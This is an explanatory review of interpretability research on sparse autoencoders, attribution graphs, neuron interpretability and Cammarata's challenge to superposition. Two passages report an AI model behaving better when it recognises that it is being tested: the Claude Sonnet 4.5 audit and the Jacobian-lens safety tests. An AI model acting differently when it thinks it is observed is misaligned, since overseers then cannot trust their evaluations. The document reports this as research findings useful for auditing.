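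The list of features was still far from complete. Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. In the largest autoencoder, 65% of the features never fired in a test on 10 million tokens. The researchers estimated that an autoencoder would need around a billion working features to have one dedicated to something that appears once in a billion tokens. Larger autoencoders also divided concepts more finely, so one San Francisco feature became two in the middle-sized autoencoder and eleven in the largest. This makes it hard to say how many features a model has, or which list of them is right.

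### Back to InceptionV1

In 2024 Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to the first five layers of the network where the Circuits program began. Her autoencoder filled gaps in the family of curve detectors and split neurons that had seemed hard to interpret into separate features. One neuron, which the Circuits team had been unable to categorize, split into features for brightness gradients, color contrast and complex edge patterns. Another, which responded most to boundaries with fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one.

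Gorton's most striking example was 3b:359, one of the "double curve" neurons. It separated mainly into a feature for each curve and a third feature that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a mistake by the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. The double-curve feature became weaker and the two single-curve features stronger.

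We would expect roughly this if the neuron were a mixture of two features. But the penalty favors descriptions that need fewer active features, and researchers choose how strong to make it. Gorton also called her study a very early report and did not try to show systematically that her examples were typical.

### Attribution graphs

A list of features doesn't explain how a model gets from one feature to another. To trace those steps, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input, so they can stand in for the layer's neurons. In the paper's version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of every later one.

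The researchers replaced the neurons of a small 18-layer model with these features. The resulting "replacement model" predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded prompts where the original was wrong or very confident. To study a single prompt, they added correction terms for the remaining errors and copied the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words. The outputs then matched the original's exactly.

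An attribution graph shows how the active features influenced one another and the output on a given prompt. The strength of each link is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the weight between the two features, much as the Circuits team had calculated contributions to a curve detector. The correction terms force the outputs to match the original model's, so the match is not evidence that the original works the same way. Researchers have to test the graph by intervening on the original model.

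In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) graphed how features interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. They asked it to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A shortcut also bypassed the intermediate Texas step. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because swapping the state features would not be expected to produce that answer if the model had only memorized the sentence.

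Even after the transcoder has been trained, each graph takes considerable work. Ameisen and colleagues typically prune about 90% of the nodes and lose 20% of the explained behavior, but the pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. Someone then has to label features, group related ones by hand and run the interventions.

All that work explains one output on one prompt, whereas understanding a curve detector's weights explains its response to any image. Ameisen and colleagues also tried to read the transcoder's weights directly, without choosing a prompt. This worked for the addition of small numbers, but interference often made the weights harder to interpret than the graphs. The labor objection therefore applies to attribution graphs too, since researchers must work through prompts one at a time, as they did with neurons.

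Lindsey and colleagues also face the charge of cherry-picking, though they were unusually open about it. They estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They called their published cases "undoubtedly a biased sample" and said that even these captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The Circuits team never gave a comparable success rate.

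### Good scores on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found a more basic problem with how researchers judge these features. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, so their features couldn't be part of any learned computation. Yet in many settings the autoencoders scored about as well as those for trained models on reconstruction and on how accurately an AI system could explain the features.

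This probably happens because a random network still carries information about the words it receives. A feature that fires on a single word is easy to explain whether or not the network does anything useful with it.

The result discredits the scores more than the autoencoders. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, made the same comparison with more kinds of tests. Trained models did only slightly better than random ones on automated explanations, but significantly better on most tests with known answers, such as whether a few features could identify a property of the text. Part of that gap may reflect how little useful information a random model contains. Heap and colleagues recommended keeping the usual scores as "useful but insufficient" and routinely comparing them with results from random networks.

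### DeepMind's change of strategy

In late 2025, Neel Nanda's mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. It would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on concrete tasks.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason. It had spent much of 2024 on them, largely trying to reduce reconstruction error for a given level of sparsity, and came to think that nobody knew how useful such reductions were. It had learned more from practical tests. The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few autoencoder features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Results on making models forget information were also poor.

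The DeepMind team preferred examples such as Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehavior in existing tests had fallen to 0%, partly because it had become better at recognizing tests. Without needing a circuit diagram of the whole model, Anthropic researchers subtracted one direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%.

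This is a strong argument for testing methods on tasks, but a weaker one for abandoning the goal of full understanding. A disappointing classifier shows that current autoencoders are not very good at classification, but their features might still be useful for something else. The DeepMind team accepted that more ambitious work could succeed with time and did not call for it to stop.

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025 as a personal opinion. He compared practical methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives small clues that can easily mislead, and compared understanding the mechanism to using a proper debugger. He also argued that developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working, and that future models may be very different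 from current ones.

Gao's main evidence came from training networks that are easier to read, the second of the solutions in *Zoom In*. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of a model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything a task did not need. Anthropic's failed attempt had instead restricted how many neurons could be active. According to Gao, about half a dozen neurons and attention channels were enough to explain some simple behaviors. A well-known 2022 circuit for a task of similar complexity had used over two dozen attention heads, with 64 channels each. He wrote that people could often fully understand the new circuits in a day.

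The tests were also fairly demanding, because a circuit still had to perform its task after the researchers replaced the activity of everything outside it with the average over the training distribution. But Gao conceded that random neurons or connections from the entire model were not nearly as interpretable as those in the chosen circuits, so whether the examples are typical remains an open question here too. Gao and colleagues found that sparser weights made models less capable, and they wrote in an Alignment Forum post that such models are extremely expensive to train. They do not expect to build frontier models this way, but hope to produce one fully interpretable model of moderate size.

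A commenter on Gao's essay raised a difficulty that smaller circuits don't remove. To be certain of any answer about a model, a person has to rule out hidden structure elsewhere that would invalidate it, so they still need to understand the whole model. Gao's reply to such worries is essentially that progress doesn't require perfection. Existing techniques score zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so researchers can start with easier tests and work up to harder ones.

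### Anthropic's work in 2026

Anthropic has continued to develop sparse autoencoders, and the June 2026 edition of its *Circuits Updates* describes a new variant. But two of its larger 2026 papers describe activations in words instead of using a learned list of features.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe an activation in writing and another to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The two models train together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, and the descriptions become more informative during training, according to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*. This saves people from labeling millions of features. In principle, though, a description could help the second model rebuild the activation and still mislead a human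 reader.

The second method, the Jacobian lens, appears in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activations would affect the model's present and later outputs, averaged over a thousand prompts. They can then list the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce. In some safety tests, the lists included "fake" and "fictional", though the model had not written that it suspected a test. When the researchers suppressed those representations, harmful tendencies sometimes appeared.

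The Jacobian lens still treats an activation as a sum of a few directions, but each direction is now labeled with a word. This limits it to concepts that fit in a single token, although extensions can handle some longer phrases. Its readings are noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model, whereas the early layers of InceptionV1 were the ones the Circuits team understood best.

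## Was superposition the wrong explanation?

In his October 2026 essay, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had built sparse autoencoders to untangle networks that were mostly never tangled. He presented the essay as "a working hypothesis". It makes two independent claims, that superposition was the wrong explanation for what the Circuits team saw in InceptionV1 and that people can read most neurons in modern language models without an autoencoder.

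Cammarata describes superposition as a second way of learning. A network normally groups related things together. According to the hypothesis, when it runs out of neurons, it starts putting unrelated things in the same neuron because they don't interfere with each other. Many groupings would work almost equally well, so a researcher would learn almost nothing about the network from finding that cats and cars share a neuron. Cammarata thinks InceptionV1 only learned by grouping related things, and sometimes did it badly.

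### InceptionV1's last layer

The Circuits team could make sense of InceptionV1's early layers, but the last layer seemed almost impossible to understand. 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, writes that researchers at the time thought people could understand only about 5% of that layer's neurons. Cammarata now blames the network's architecture, which he says made the later layers "overflow", and weak interpretability tools, which he says made the overflow look like incoherence.

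To test this, he trained ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network with residual connections, and compared it with InceptionV1, using the same training data and a similar number of parameters, according to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026). A residual connection adds a layer's output to its input instead of replacing the input. In InceptionV1, any information a late layer uses must pass through the neurons of every layer before it. Residual connections let information bypass those neurons, which plausibly frees them for more specific jobs.

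Cammarata reports that with these changes, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are "easily interpretable". He calls the result the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. In a small version, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger version has separate neurons for specific cars.

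The 99% figure is hard to weigh because Cammarata's summary in the essay doesn't define "easily interpretable" or say who or what judged the neurons. The standard matters, because Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found in 2023 that people could match images to InceptionV1's units about as well as to those of a large ConvNeXt. Their test was easy and used a different ConvNeXt from Cammarata's, but a jump from 5% to 99% should still have made some difference to their results. They also found little difference between early and late units in most models. Perhaps InceptionV1's late neurons were never as incoherent as people thought, which would support part of Cammarata's argument but make the improvement he reports smaller.

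The comparison also doesn't show what was wrong with the old network. Superposition is a hypothesis about what networks do when they have too little room, so an overflowing layer is compatible with it. Two networks with the same number of parameters can also have different numbers of neurons in their last layers. A better test is to look inside the old design, which Cammarata also did. He retrained the original architecture, which still produced messy deep layers, and followed the least legible neurons he could find. He saw them spread into "reasonable, adjacent territory" and found no arbitrary mixtures.

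### The cat-and-car neuron

Cammarata now thinks neuron 4e:55 detects a sharp V shape that opens outward. This contradicts the Circuits team's earlier statement, which explicitly denied that cats and cars excited the neuron through some subtle common feature. DeepTech深科技 reports that fox faces and rising flames or jets of water also excite the neuron, and that soft, rounded shapes usually suppress it.

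The original team had relied on optimized images full of whiskers and fur. As 高 describes the new argument, those images were misleading because ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs that an optimizer maximizing activation tends to add bits of them whatever the neuron detects. Cammarata's team adjusted the procedure so that the images activated the network more like real photographs do. They also looked for what pushes the neuron's value furthest below zero and found round faces, balls and wheels.

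The flames and water jets are good evidence because they have neither fur nor headlights. The evidence from negative values is more indirect. These values show what the weights leading into the neuron select against, but InceptionV1 replaces them with zero, so later layers receive no signal that an image was especially round.

The whiskers still need an explanation. The optimizer added them because they raised the activation, so the neuron must respond to them at least a little, even if they rarely matter in photographs. A V shape doesn't obviously explain the cat legs on the original list of triggers either. Plain drawings of Vs would be better evidence than more photographs, just as synthetic curves were for 3b:379. The V is probably a large part of what 4e:55 detects, but the neuron could also respond to fur.

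If the V explanation is right, it also weakens the case for preferring feature visualization to photographs, since the photographs of flames appear to have been more informative here.

The more important reversal may concern the car circuit from *Zoom In*, which Cammarata and Olah found in 2019. They assumed that later neurons could recover the car signal from the pattern across a group of dog neurons, but Cammarata now says that "nothing reads that combination". He says his team used AI agents to trace the signals and cut connections, and concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and looks symmetrical. This information helps the network recognize both cars and dogs, and it flows on to the circuits for each.

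The right thing to test is whether a later layer recovers the car. If none does, the circuit is not an example of superposition, whatever the neurons respond to. Cammarata adds that he never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example. This is weaker evidence, since most researchers moved on to autoencoders and weren't looking for circuits made of neurons.

### Recursive generalization

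Some neurons still respond to things that seem to have little in common. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires new triggers during training that develop from its earlier ones. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last triggers would probably call them unrelated. The idea first appeared in a subsection of the 2021 paper on CLIP, but Cammarata had not yet watched neurons change during training.

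The two explanations make different predictions. Under superposition, the things that share a neuron can be completely unrelated, and sharing works best when they rarely occur together. Under recursive generalization, a series of small steps should connect them, and those steps should appear in order during training.

People are good at inventing such steps afterwards. Bricken and colleagues found a single neuron that responded to Korean text and academic citations, among other things, and someone with enough imagination could connect the two. Watching the steps happen is much better evidence, and Cammarata writes that the pattern "holds up everywhere I've seen". The pattern would be more convincing with a control in which judges tried to connect both real and random pairs of triggers without knowing which were real.

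Recursive generalization also leaves part of the original problem unsolved, because one weight can still stand for several connections. If the "iy" neuron excites a later neuron, a researcher still has to find out whether the later neuron is using the spelling or the phrase. Related meanings make the answer easier to guess.

Cammarata also tried to force superposition to appear. DeepTech深科技 reports that he cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. 高 identifies the layer as 3b, where the curve detectors are, and notes that no residual connection let information bypass it. All ten neurons were readable. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others responded to circles.

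The result fits recursive generalization, but it is weaker evidence against superposition than it seems. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, superposition appeared only when few features were active at once. The curve detector 3b:379 fires in 11% of cases. If the other neurons in its layer fired that often, about 53 of the 480 would be active together, far too many to recover from ten numbers. With that many active features, the toy model keeps the most important ones and drops the rest. Compressing the layer less, or compressing a later layer with rarer features, would be a fairer test. A network can also keep its neurons readable by dropping distinctions it no longer has room for, though it loses some accuracy.

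### What about the autoencoders?

Anyone who argues that InceptionV1 was never tangled has to explain why autoencoders seemed to untangle it. With autoencoders, Gorton found curve features at angles where no single neuron responds, and split some confusing neurons into parts that made more sense. According to 高, Cammarata answers that the autoencoder features he examined were several times broader than the original neurons, which suggests that autoencoders can create the problem they are supposed to solve.

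That doesn't explain Gorton's examples, in which the features were narrower than the neurons. But several of them fit his account reasonably well. One neuron responds to curves at two angles, and another responds to boundaries in general and to the edges of fur in particular. Each neuron's triggers are closely related, unlike those of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

The missing curve detectors are harder to explain if neurons are assumed to be the network's natural parts. Nearby detectors presumably represent the angles between them jointly, so a list of neurons omits those angles. This isn't superposition in Cammarata's sense, because no unrelated features share a neuron. But it does mean some features are combinations of neurons, which *Zoom In* already included in its definition. Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much such combinations matter, according to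 *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*.

### One main job

The claims about language models concern neuron poles, meaning one sign of a neuron's activation. InceptionV1's neurons pass on only positive values, but those in most current language models can pass on both. Each computes two weighted sums of its input, a gate g and a second value u, and multiplies them:

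activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

When g is well below zero, SiLU(g) is close to zero and the neuron contributes almost nothing. When g is large and positive, the sign of u decides the sign of the activation. The neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers, w, and adds the result to the model's residual stream. A positive activation moves the stream in the direction of w and a negative one moves it the opposite way, so it makes sense to ask what each sign is for.

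In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have a single main job, though many of these also have minor related uses. About 7% have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He contrasts this with two results from 2023. OpenAI's automated project found about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In Anthropic's one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

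The models, tools and standards all differed, so the jump from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure progress on any one of them. Cammarata says the 90% depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation one includes. For example, a neuron that fires strongly for the Titanic fires weakly for other voyages and for steam engines of the period. An automated tool also listed some unrelated functions for this neuron because it looked only at the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. Cammarata had wanted to leave out the overall score, but early reviewers felt lost without one.

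Testing what a description predicts gives better evidence than counting a neuron's jobs. In a test that DeepTech深科技 describes, AI agents wrote new text for 200 randomly chosen neurons using only a description of each one. They wrote some passages that should activate the neuron and others that were close in meaning but should not. Among the descriptions that the researchers could evaluate, 76% of the passages that should activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of those that should not. Including passages close in meaning makes this test stricter than OpenAI's in 2023, which could easily miss the difference between "2000" and "2001". A description can still predict most of the new examples while leaving out a rare second job.

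### Sparse is not the same as readable

In November, Goodfire published a more technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which the neurons in each layer are divided into groups called experts and a router chooses a few experts for each token. The chosen experts contain 4,096 neurons per layer. When the researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

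Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3% of their range. If the model barely uses the weak responses, a description that ignores them may miss little that is important. This helps answer the old objection that a neuron's strongest responses can be misleading.

But we can learn little from the ablation about what the neurons mean. When Bricken and colleagues allowed only one neuron in a model to be active at a time, the model was as sparse as possible, but its neurons were still polysemantic. Conversely, a neuron that measured the brightness of every image would be constantly active but very easy to understand.

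Tigges and colleagues therefore tested meaning separately. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output, then grouped its activations into "modes" by the neuron's function. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. They also switched neurons off, then replaced the strong activations with values predicted from written descriptions. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo. In another test, they predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which made the test easy. They concede that some neurons are polysemantic.

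Grouping activations by their role in a circuit is better than asking whether the triggers look alike, but it is a different standard from the one in the original dispute. Under this standard, a neuron with two unrelated triggers could count as having one function if later layers use its response to both in the same way.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It fixed the increase in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed on each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed still rose about twentyfold. The same happened in the other families of dense models, which use all of their neurons on every token:

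| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The test itself may account for part of the rise. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% increase allows them less additional error. Still, 286,000 neurons are too many for anyone to read to explain one token, even if each has a clear meaning.

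Goodfire's 7.8% also looks less impressive when the model's shared expert is included. Goodfire's researchers left alone this group of neurons, which works on every token. With those neurons counted, inneratom-ai calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share to 12% for the same loss.

In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens together. inneratom-ai has not yet checked this in Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. Despite the post's title, none of these results contradicts the 90% figure, because the study did not label any neurons. A labeling study is next.

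### What the critics disputed

The essay drew extravagant praise and some sharp criticism, much of it about how broadly its findings apply. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire therefore has a good deal to gain if neurons turn out to be interpretable.

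*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* summarizes three objections that MIT Technology Review collected. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. His criticism is too harsh on the InceptionV1 experiments, which test specific claims, but it fairly describes how Cammarata extends their results to neural networks in general. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture.

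Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. He estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside top models. His figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because most of the computation is in how neurons combine, and researchers can know the main job of most neurons without understanding that. Cammarata conceded that some people had taken his claims too far and said that he was not offering a full solution.

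testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raised a different worry. Part of the original purpose of this research was to anticipate harmful behavior in unfamiliar situations. Goodfire's main measurements describe what neurons do on ordinary text, and an average loss can hide serious damage in rare cases.

The closest thing to a response from Anthropic is a paper from its Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), which supports parts of both positions. It looks at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" in response to both a question about password-cracking software, for John the Ripper, and one about the author of a Gospel, for the apostle. Judged only by what makes it fire, the neuron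 looks like a clear case of polysemanticity.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to work with neurons directly. But the John neuron doesn't fit recursive generalization very well, since the software and the Gospel have little in common apart from the answer.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also tested whether neurons are useful, a test DeepMind's team had urged researchers to apply to autoencoders. They report that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.
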